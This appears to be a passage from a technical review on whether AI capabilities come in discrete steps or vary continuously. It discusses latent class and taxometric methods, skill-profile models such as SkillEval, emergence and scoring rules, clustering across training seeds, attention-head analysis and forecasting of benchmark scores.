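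The same researchers repeated parts of the exercise with answers on a five-point scale. They used ten items, 300 to 1,500 respondents and five true structures: two pure classes, three pure classes, two continuous factors without classes, and two classes with either one or two factors inside each. For each structure and sample size, they generated 30 data sets and fitted seven models. Pure classes remained easy to distinguish from continuous variation. When ability varied within classes, latent class models fitted clearly worse. When it didn't, the criteria sometimes favoured a factor model, but its near-zero loadings revealed the mistake.

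Detecting classes whose members also differed in ability was much harder. For two classes with one factor and 400 respondents, the most lenient criterion selected a second class in only 23% of the data sets, and the stricter ones always selected a single class. Under similar conditions but with continuous scores, a likelihood-ratio test had found the second class about 70% of the time. Increasing the sample to 1,500 made little difference. The researchers attributed the problem to the penalty for extra parameters, since a second class added 42.

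Tables of AI results can be large enough to cause the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues fitted the DINA model to the answers of 2,765 AI models on 903 items. An extra class with its own difficulty for every item would add about 900 parameters and raise the BIC penalty by roughly 7,200. But the table has 2.5 million answers, so BIC would favor the extra class if it raised the average predicted probability of an actual answer from, say, 60% to 60.09%. A statistical model that ignores lucky guesses or a shared preference for option A could easily misfit by that much. A lower BIC is therefore weak evidence that an extra class of AI models is real.

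In *Comparison of Multidimensional Item Response Models*, Haberman, von Davier and Lee (2008) compare models with normally distributed abilities to models in which abilities take a limited number of values. They describe efficient methods for both, so ease of calculation is no reason to prefer either view.

### The shape of the distribution

A histogram can distinguish two classes from a continuum even when both produce the same correlations. The general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 AI models implies a correlation of about 0.75 between any two benchmarks. Two equally large classes would produce that correlation if their averages differed by 1.73 standard deviations on every benchmark. The standard deviation within each class would be half that of the full sample, so the averages would be about 3.5 within-class standard deviations apart. If scores within each class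 followed a bell curve, the histogram of any one benchmark would have two obvious peaks.

At a correlation of 0.5 or lower, the same calculation gives a histogram with a single peak, and the classes would be visible only after averaging over several benchmarks. Long tests help for the same reason. On 903 items, luck moves an AI model's score by less than two percentage points, so three located classes would appear as three narrow clumps. Record ECI scores have risen from 137 to 174 through many intermediate values, which is evidence against there being only two or three levels of capability.

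A smooth spread of total scores doesn't count against the idea that ability consists of many all-or-nothing skills, because 28 such skills can add up to nearly any total. To test that idea, researchers would have to check, for each skill, whether each AI model solves either most of the items or very few.

An unusually shaped distribution doesn't prove that there are classes, because a continuous trait can be skewed, and a mixture of two or three bell curves will often fit a skewed distribution better than a single bell curve.

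### Taxometric tests

Taxometric methods test data for patterns that a hidden category would produce. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed them to find out whether vulnerability to schizophrenia is a category (a *taxon*) or a matter of degree.

One method, MAXCOV, uses the covariance formula above. The analyst sorts AI models into slices by their score on one measure, then calculates the covariance between two other measures within each slice. If there are two classes, this covariance is $p(1-p)\delta_i\delta_j$, where $p$ is the share of the strong class in the slice. With gaps of 0.5, it is 0.012 in slices where 5% or 95% of the models are strong, and 0.063 where half are. Plotted across the slices, the covariance therefore peaks in the middle, whereas a continuous trait ideally gives a flat line.

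Real plots are less clear. On right-or-wrong items, for example, a continuous trait also produces lower covariances at the extremes, where nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. Researchers originally judged the plots by eye. Since 2007 they have increasingly simulated two sets of data that resemble the real data, one with a taxon and one with a continuous trait, and compared the plots. If $d_D$ is the distance between the real plot and the continuous simulation and $d_T$ is its distance from the taxon simulation, the comparison curve fit index is

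$$\text{CCFI}=\frac{d_D}{d_D+d_T}.$$

An index value above 0.55 favours a taxon, a value below 0.45 favours a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous. In one set of simulations, averaging the index over several taxometric methods identified the true structure 99.4% of the time.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used this index, from 183 articles. About 76% favoured a continuum, 17% favoured a taxon, and the rest were ambiguous. The estimated average index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. None of the 17 research areas, which ranged from mood disorders to normal personality, clearly favoured categories. Seven individual variables remained plausible taxa, including autism, problem gambling and biological sex, but other researchers had replicated most of these results only once.

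The meta-analysis also shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Among findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured a taxon. For schizotypy, a set of personality traits related to schizophrenia, 29 of the 33 older findings favoured a taxon, but only one of the 11 findings that used the index did. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier taxa were spurious. An analysis that finds classes of AI models should therefore show that the same procedure does not find them in data simulated from a continuum.

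These results are only a weak guide to the structure of AI capabilities, because most concern personality and mental disorders rather than skills. AI models also differ because of a few choices by developers, and one such choice, such as whether to include reasoning training, could split them into two groups.

### Rules on the balance scale

The best-known evidence for discrete states in human reasoning comes from a task in which children see weights on both sides of a beam and predict whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed in 1976 that children follow one of four rules:

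- Rule I: Compare only the weights.
- Rule II: Compare the weights, and use the distances from the centre if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: Consider both weight and distance, but guess when they point in opposite directions.
- Rule IV: Multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

The rules predict very different success rates on four types of problem. In a conflict problem, one side has more weight and the other has its weight farther from the fulcrum.

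| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights differ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the distances differ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, side with greater distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 75% | 67% | 100% |

A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III gets a lower average score and falls from 100% to 33% correct on conflict problems in which the heavier side goes down. The Rasch and two-parameter models don't allow such a drop when ability rises.

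Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas tested the theory with latent class analysis, most extensively in a 2002 study of 805 people aged 5 to 19. They found that children use rules and that these rules differ by age. But some children did not follow a rule consistently, and Jansen and van der Maas proposed that development includes gradual as well as sudden transitions.

The drop between Rules II and III is evidence against a single scale but not against continuity, since it could also come from two continuous tendencies, one to consider weight and one to consider distance. The evidence for discrete states is that children's answers cluster around the patterns the rules predict. This is persuasive because the problems were chosen so that different rules lead to different answers. AI benchmark problems rarely have this property.

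Researchers could design such items for AI models. Suppose an AI model compares decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. It would correctly say that 0.45 is greater than 0.3 but wrongly say that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. On a test with many problems of both kinds, it would score near 100% on the first kind and near 0% on the second. An AI model with a weak but sound grasp of decimals would make errors on both.

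### Skill profiles for 3,811 AI models

In October 2026 Arda and colleagues published SkillEval, a comparison of skill profiles with latent trait models. It covers 3,811 AI models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MATH. A language model listed the skills each item requires, and the researchers grouped the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. A small neural network estimated each AI model's mastery of each skill and predicted its answers.

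The two competitors were the two-parameter logistic model, which gives each AI model one ability, and IRTNet, a neural network that gives each AI model between 232 and 1,024 abilities without assigning them any meaning. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Statistical model | AUC, known items | AUC, new items | Correlation between repeated fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter logistic | 86.2 | – | – |
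| IRTNet | 81.4 to 81.7 | 75.0 to 75.4 | about 0 |
| SkillEval | 81.7 | 72.2 | 0.96 |

For known items, the researchers hid some of the answers to each item and predicted them from the rest. The two-parameter model did best, even though it describes each AI model with a single number. It cannot predict results on new items, because it estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from answers to that item.

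The last column shows whether a skill or dimension ranks AI models the same way when the researchers repeat the fit from a different random start. SkillEval's profiles barely changed. IRTNet's dimensions were unrelated from one fit to the next, and the correlations reached only 0.10 to 0.43 even after the best possible rotation of one fit onto another. A profile that changes with each refit is of little use for diagnosing strengths and weaknesses.

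None of this tests whether mastery is discrete, because SkillEval allows any mastery value between 0 and 1, so all three models compared are continuous. *A Comparison of Mixed and Partial Membership Diagnostic Classification Models* concludes that diagnosis models with partial mastery are similar, and perhaps structurally equivalent, to sufficiently complex latent trait models with several dimensions. SkillEval's stability comes from its fixed Q-matrix, which ties each dimension to a named skill and would do so whether mastery was graded or all-or-nothing.

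The two-parameter model's higher accuracy doesn't settle the question either. It estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination freely, whereas SkillEval predicts them from the item's text. The 4.5-point gap may therefore reflect better information about the items rather than a better description of the AI models.

SkillEval provides evidence that AI models differ in more than overall ability. Among AI models with the same overall accuracy, estimated mastery of a skill had an average correlation of 0.35 with success on hidden items for that skill. Randomly reassigning the skill labels within each benchmark reduced this to 0.22. But the benchmarks already divide their items into 38 subtasks, and after controlling for accuracy on these, the correlation was only 0.02, so the 100 skills added almost nothing to the subtask scores.

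Another of the study's results is weaker evidence against a single scale than it sounds. The strongest overall model failed about 732 of the 1,905 test items, and on 723 of them, at least one AI model with no more than 13 billion parameters succeeded. Thousands of AI models took the test, many of them small, so lucky guesses alone could account for many of these successes.

Some of the more detailed results bear on discreteness. Arda and colleagues describe a book-trading problem that requires tracking both the order of events and who holds which object. AI models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, those with only one skill 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and those with neither 10% of the time. The strict DINA rule predicts the same success rate for all three groups that lack at least one skill. If each skill instead contributed a fixed amount on the logistic scale,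 models with both would succeed about 56% of the time. The observed pattern lies between the two predictions, though one illustrative item can't support a general conclusion.

The researchers also looked for pairs of skills in which AI models with the rarer skill nearly always had the more common one. Of the 55 AI models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered divisibility had mastered dice rolls. This asymmetry suggests that divisibility is a prerequisite for dice rolls, but a single continuous ability would also produce it if dice problems are harder, because an AI model able enough for the harder skill will usually be able enough for the easier one.

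To draw these links, the researchers counted a skill as mastered if the predicted success rate on its items was above 50%. They found 304 links with this cut-off, 391 at 40% and 209 at 60%. Only 29 links appeared at all three. Moving the cut-off would have changed little if most AI models solved either nearly all or nearly none of a skill's items, so these changes suggest that mastery of these 100 broad skills is graded. However, some of the changes may be due to the researchers' removal of redundant links, which makes the surviving links less stable.

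### Copies of a few base models

Thousands of AI models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies of far fewer base models, each copy trained a little further for a particular purpose. These copies can make the response data appear to contain classes when none exist.

Suppose ability varies continuously across base models, and five of them have abilities of −1.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. Users fine-tune 200 copies of each, which changes ability by only about 0.1. A histogram of the 1,000 copies has five narrow peaks, and a latent class analysis will find five classes with great confidence. But these classes only reflect which base models people chose to copy. A sixth base model could have an ability of 0.5, where there had been a gap.

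Copies also inherit their base model's particular mistakes. If a base model misreads a common phrase, all 200 of its copies may fail the same items, which breaks local independence and can produce a spurious class.

The usual formulas also overstate how much evidence the copies provide. When $n$ respondents fall into groups of $m$ and members of a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

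$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 AI models in groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 6. The BIC formula would still use 1,000, and the log-likelihood would count each inherited mistake 200 times.

A similar problem in psychology is the *institutional pseudotaxon*, in which a researcher combines two distinct samples, such as hospital patients and healthy students, and finds two spurious categories. Haslam and colleagues found that combining samples this way had no significant overall effect on the fit index. AI samples may be more vulnerable because copies of an AI system resemble one another far more closely than two patients do.

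Model families in SkillEval's data differ in more than their average ability. Arda and colleagues searched for links between skills separately in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, each with at least 100 AI models. Any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the links found in either. An apparent prerequisite may therefore reflect how one developer trains its models.

The simplest remedy is to keep one AI model per base model, but this discards most of the data. Another is a multilevel model, which describes differences between families separately from differences within them. The family level can be discrete or continuous. In the simulations in *Distinguishing Continuous and Discrete Approaches to Multilevel Mixture IRT Models*, versions with a few classes of groups recovered the parameters and class memberships better than the continuous version or versions with more classes.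 Performance also depended on how far apart the classes were and how much ability varied between groups.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare statistical models that differ only in whether mastery is discrete. The best pair is the ordinary DINA model, which scores mastery as 0 or 1, and the partial-mastery version that Shang and colleagues applied to fraction problems, which also allows scores in between. Both models would need to use the same Q-matrix.

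Comparing three more models would help interpret the result. A two-parameter model that allows for guessing would show whether skills are needed at all. A model with three or four located classes would represent the idea that capability comes in stages. A higher-order model, in which all-or-nothing skills depend on general ability, would show whether discrete skills do better once the analysis accounts for their correlations.

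The researchers should then hide part of the table, fit every statistical model to the rest, and compare the probabilities each one gave to the hidden answers. Prediction on hidden answers penalises needless complexity without a formula for counting parameters. A suitable measure is the average *log loss*,

$$-\big[x\ln p+(1-x)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the predicted chance of success. The loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. For a prediction of 90%, it is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The AUC is less suitable because it depends only on the order of the predictions and not on whether the probabilities are accurate.

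Hiding single responses at random is not enough to tell the DINA model from the partial-mastery model. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of having mastered a skill, and the success rates are 90% with mastery and 10% without it. The DINA model gives it a 50% chance on each item, and so does the partial-mastery model with a mastery score of 0.5. The difference appears only when researchers hide ten items for the same skill and predict the results together.

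| Right answers out of ten | All-or-nothing mastery | Mastery score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 46% | 5% |
| 3 to 7 | 7% | 89% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 5% |

The test should therefore hold out blocks of items that share a skill and score each statistical model on the joint probability it assigns to all the answers in a block. The items should be new problems of the same type, so that a statistical model can't succeed by memorising which AI models solved which item.

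Hiding answers at random has another weakness when the hidden answer belongs to a fine-tuned model. The table still contains answers from other models with the same base, so a class that merely identifies the base model will predict the hidden answer very well. Researchers should hold out whole families instead. For example, they could estimate the Q-matrix and item parameters without any Qwen models, give each Qwen model a short test to estimate its profile, and predict its remaining answers. Arda and colleagues showed that short tests can work for AI models outside the training set. Using answers to 20 well-chosen questions, they predicted the benchmark scores of 200 such models with an average error of about six percentage points, as accurately as with 100 randomly chosen questions.

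Holding out whole benchmarks would also show whether the skills apply beyond the items used to define them. When Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval without MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, its AUC on those two benchmarks was 47, no better than chance. Some IFEval skills had no items in the training data, but most IFEval items involved only skills that had some.

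Broad skill labels can make all-or-nothing skills look graded, so the researchers should also repeat the comparison with increasingly narrow skills and see whether any advantage of partial mastery on new items shrinks. SkillEval's AUC on new items stayed between 71.6 and 72.1 as the number of skills rose from 50 to 500. But SkillEval allows partial mastery, so this result doesn't show whether an all-or-nothing version would have matched it with narrower skills.

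Finally, the researchers should test the whole procedure on simulated answers, some generated from discrete skills and some from graded ones, with the same families and copies as the real data. If the procedure often picks the wrong explanation for the simulated answers, its results on real AI models would be weak evidence.

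## Whether AI capabilities grow in steps

Statistical models fitted to the answers of finished AI models give only indirect evidence about mastery states. Researchers can also watch a skill appear by testing AI models of increasing size or successive checkpoints of one training run. An all-or-nothing skill should appear abruptly in any single run, while a graded ability would normally produce partial success first. The results depend heavily on whether researchers look at one answer, one skill or a whole benchmark, and on whether they average over several training runs.

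### Emergence and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about $2\times10^{22}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), where the score jumped. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at about $5\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, but PaLM beat chance at $2.5\times10^{24}$.

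In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose the right answer has $L$ tokens (words, parts of words or, in arithmetic, digits) and an AI model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so the model's chance of success is $p^L$. If its loss on each token is $\ell$, then $p=e^{-\ell}$ and its chance of success is $e^{-L\ell}$. The table applies this formula to ten-token answers from a series of AI models, each with half the loss of the one before.

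| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 500 questions, the first two models would most likely score exactly zero. Exact match works like the DINA rule, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, just as one missing skill does. A sharp rise in the exact-match score is therefore poor evidence for mastery states.

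When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps became smooth improvements. Adding test questions showed that even the smallest models scored better than chance under exact match. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

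Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to the right answer rose with scale, even among small models whose scores stayed close to chance. They still considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, partly because emergence also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

Later work has found thresholds on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked model checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. It used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (a squared prediction error). Both began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence that improvement starts late, but not that it is sudden, since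 performance can rise gradually after the threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not all. Researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in networks' internal representations.

### Repeated runs form two clusters

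Most of this dispute concerned curves based on a single training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small networks at each size, identical except for the random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. In another, they trained 250 per size to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. Both tests require a procedure that works beyond the lengths seen in training.

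At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters: those that had largely learned the general procedure and those that had not. This explains how gradual change can look like a leap. For example, successful runs might score 90% and failed runs 5%, while the share of successful runs rises gradually with size.

| Runs that succeed | Mean score | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
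| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

When the share of networks that succeed rises from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each of these two sizes has a 36% chance of seeing a breakthrough (0.6 × 0.6), a 16% chance of a collapse and a 48% chance of no change. Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds whose scores on the counting task rose suddenly with size and others whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

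In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was between two and three layers, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. But the number of layers must be whole, so the experiment can't distinguish a true threshold from a steep rise. It does show that this minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

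On the counting task, the mean score first fell and then recovered as the networks became wider, although the successful runs kept improving. The mean fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A single ability score fitted to the means would have made the networks appear to be getting worse at counting.

The clusters don't depend on exact-match scoring. The researchers also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which has no cut-off between right and wrong, and the runs still formed two groups.

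### The MMLU experiment and the dip test

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, and reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training it on mixes of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random values for each mix.

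When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data mix, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. Increasing the model's size had a similar effect to increasing the share of MMLU questions. At a 10% share, runs of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or higher.

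A score of 0% is far below chance, so the failed runs weren't giving valid answers. The two clusters therefore separate runs that relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from runs that didn't. Knowledge of the subjects varied within the upper cluster. The experiment is good evidence that command of the answer format is a discrete state, but not that knowledge of law or medicine is.

Zhao and colleagues tested for separate peaks with Hartigan's dip test. Let $F(x)$ be the share of runs with a loss of at most $x$. The test statistic is

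$$D=\min_{G}\,\max_{x}\,|F(x)-G(x)|,$$

where $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The dip $D$ is therefore the gap that remains after fitting the best single-peaked distribution. It is close to zero for data with one peak and reaches 0.25 for two equally large and perfectly tight clusters. For the continuous loss at the 10% share, the p-value was below 0.001, which means that a single-peaked population would produce a dip this large less than once in a thousand samples.

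The dip test doesn't count a skewed distribution with one peak as two classes, as a fitted mixture of bell curves can. The researchers also found that the loss on the general training text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so ordinary noise in training doesn't explain the clusters.

Even so, a quantity that varies continuously inside the network could also produce two peaks. Suppose this quantity is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of success depends on it through a logistic curve with a discrimination of 5, centred on the average run. Two thirds of the runs would then have a chance of success below 10% or above 90%. The observed clusters show that *behaviour* is close to all-or-nothing, but determining whether the underlying mechanism is discrete would require examining the network's internal workings.

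A grammar experiment suggests that whether capabilities grow in steps can also depend on a network's size. Networks were trained to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The example questions in their training data fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule, which moves the first one. With one mix of training data, three-layer networks applied the rules inconsistently, and their scores formed a single cluster at about 70% on sentences where the rules differ. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored 0%, which means they consistently followed one rule or the other, much as children do on balance-scale problems.

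These results have the structure of a higher-order diagnosis model, with size or training data in place of general ability. The model from each training run either has the skill or lacks it, and the probability of having it rises more or less smoothly with size or data.

### Inside a single training run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a skill appears. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. For example, a prompt might contain a string and then repeat all but its last token, which the model had to supply.

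On this repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. This probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule can't have created the jump.

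To find the cause, they examined *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. The weights a head gives to these positions are its attention pattern. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the first checkpoint that solves the task and the one just before it.
2. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record every head's attention pattern.
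3. Run the prompt through the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by the later version, and measure how much the probability of the correct token changes. Repeat for each head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

The replacement closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, so the earlier one could now do the task. In the repetition task, the model needed both an important head that had learned to look at the previous token and another that had learned to find the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint apparently already had everything else the task required. A skill can therefore develop gradually but appear suddenly, once the model learns the last part it needs.

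Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps on three other tasks: repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and working out which person a sentence refers to. They also built artificial tasks in which the correct attention pattern was known. In ordinary training on these tasks, the loss went through long plateaus and sudden drops. When they nudged the heads towards the correct pattern from the start, learning became smooth and almost immediate. This is strong evidence that finding the pattern is the bottleneck, at least on tasks of this kind.

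However, different copying prompts became solvable at different times in the same run, so copying was not a single skill acquired all at once. The prompts also relied on only partly overlapping sets of heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, of the heads that mattered for at least one prompt in a pair, an average of 23% mattered for both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. A test with many copying prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise than any single prompt, and a Q-matrix with one column for copying would be too coarse.

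An abrupt change can also have predictable timing. *Induction heads* complete a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training steps before they appear,

$$T=e^{\alpha}B^{\beta}C^{\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the number of text sequences per step and $C$ is the length of each. The fitted exponents are about −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling the number of sequences cuts the steps by 28% and doubling their length cuts them by about a third. Across configurations for which the formula predicts anything from about 700 steps to about 18,000, it fitted with an R² of 0.968.

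### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, typically as a power law, which seems hard to reconcile with skills that arrive abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived the power law from discrete skills, which they call *quanta*. They assume that each quantum is either learned or not, that networks learn the most useful ones first, and that the frequency with which text calls for the quanta follows a power law. The $k$-th most common quantum matters for a share

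$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions, where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

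The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above its minimum, $L_n-a$, is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned.

With $\alpha=1$, the most common quantum accounts for 61% of predictions, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. After a model has learned 10 quanta, 5.8% of the avoidable loss remains; after 100, 0.6%; and after 1,000, 0.06%. The early steps are large, but the thousandth quantum removes less than a millionth of the original avoidable loss, too little to see as a step on a plot.

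If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, a network's size determines how many quanta it can hold, and loss is a power law in size with the same exponent. A network also needs a certain number of examples to learn each quantum, and only a larger data set contains enough examples of the rarer ones. The number of quanta learned from a data set of size $D$ therefore grows in proportion to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and loss is a power law in $D$ with a smaller exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

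Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work in an artificial setting. They trained networks on a mixture of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned the individual subtasks abruptly, but the overall loss followed a smooth power law.

The results on real language were less clear-cut. In Pythia models, loss fell as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of about 0.083, so ten times as many parameters removed only 17% of the avoidable loss. Loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The losses on individual tokens did not form the two clusters expected if every token depended on one all-or-nothing skill.

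Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens are *polygenic*, meaning that several quanta each help a little. This saves the hypothesis but makes it hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that treating much of learning as continuous may be simpler, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that all learning is discrete. They also had only one run per model size, so some apparent jumps could be noise. Baherwani and colleagues have since studied repeated runs for one proposed quantum, continuing numbered lists, and found that Pythia models do learn it abruptly.

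A smooth aggregate curve, such as the linear trend in the ECI, can hide many small steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which breakthroughs during training were frequent but invisible in the aggregate loss.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

If capabilities grow in steps, small models might not indicate what larger ones will do, so forecasting is a practical test of whether growth is stepped. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) noted that pretraining loss is predictable, but that attempts to predict specific capabilities have a poor record.

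Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%) after a standard transformation of the loss. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or rose in a "breakthrough". This standard is strict because it counts an S-shaped rise as a breakthrough, even though an S-curve can be smooth. The 39% therefore measures how often progress is linear, not how often it is gradual. It is more troubling for forecasters that the same commonsense test gave a clean trend in one experimental setup and a curve that changed direction in another, where details such as the number of answer options differed.

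Better results came from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained AI models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy $Q$ on 12 benchmarks to training compute $C$ with

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

This is the same kind of curve as in the exact-match calculation above, where $-\ln Q$ is the loss per token times the length of the answer. The formula predicted the accuracy of AI models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used to fit it, with an average error of two percentage points. The largest average error, on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, was 5.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so their method can forecast how a capability will grow once it is visible, but not when a new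 one will appear.

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure progress before it shows up in ordinary scores. They made each problem easier by a controllable amount, for example by revealing part of a worked solution. Small AI models that fail almost every original problem can solve some of the hinted ones. The core of the formula they fitted is

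$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3),$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of training compute and $H$ is the amount of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. This is essentially a latent trait model in which compute raises ability and hints lower difficulty. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of language models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Without hints, models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs solved at most about 2% of GSM8K problems. Here the hints came from a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt and influenced the choice of each token. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the researchers predicted to within three points the 25.9% accuracy of a model with a thousand times more compute. An ordinary fit to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too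 low. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, using hints that reveal part of the solution, or hints from the stronger model, reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is strong evidence that a sudden rise in a benchmark score can follow a long period of gradual, hidden progress. It doesn't show that individual skills grow gradually, because each point in the fit is an average over many problems. A finer test would be to track one problem through one training run and check whether the help the model needs to solve it falls gradually or drops suddenly to zero.

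Random variation between runs mattered here too. The average forecasting error in the Delphi experiment was 3.3 points with several seeds for most amounts of compute, and 10.2 points with one seed for each amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not look for clusters, but the difference is what one would expect if single runs are poor estimates of the average.

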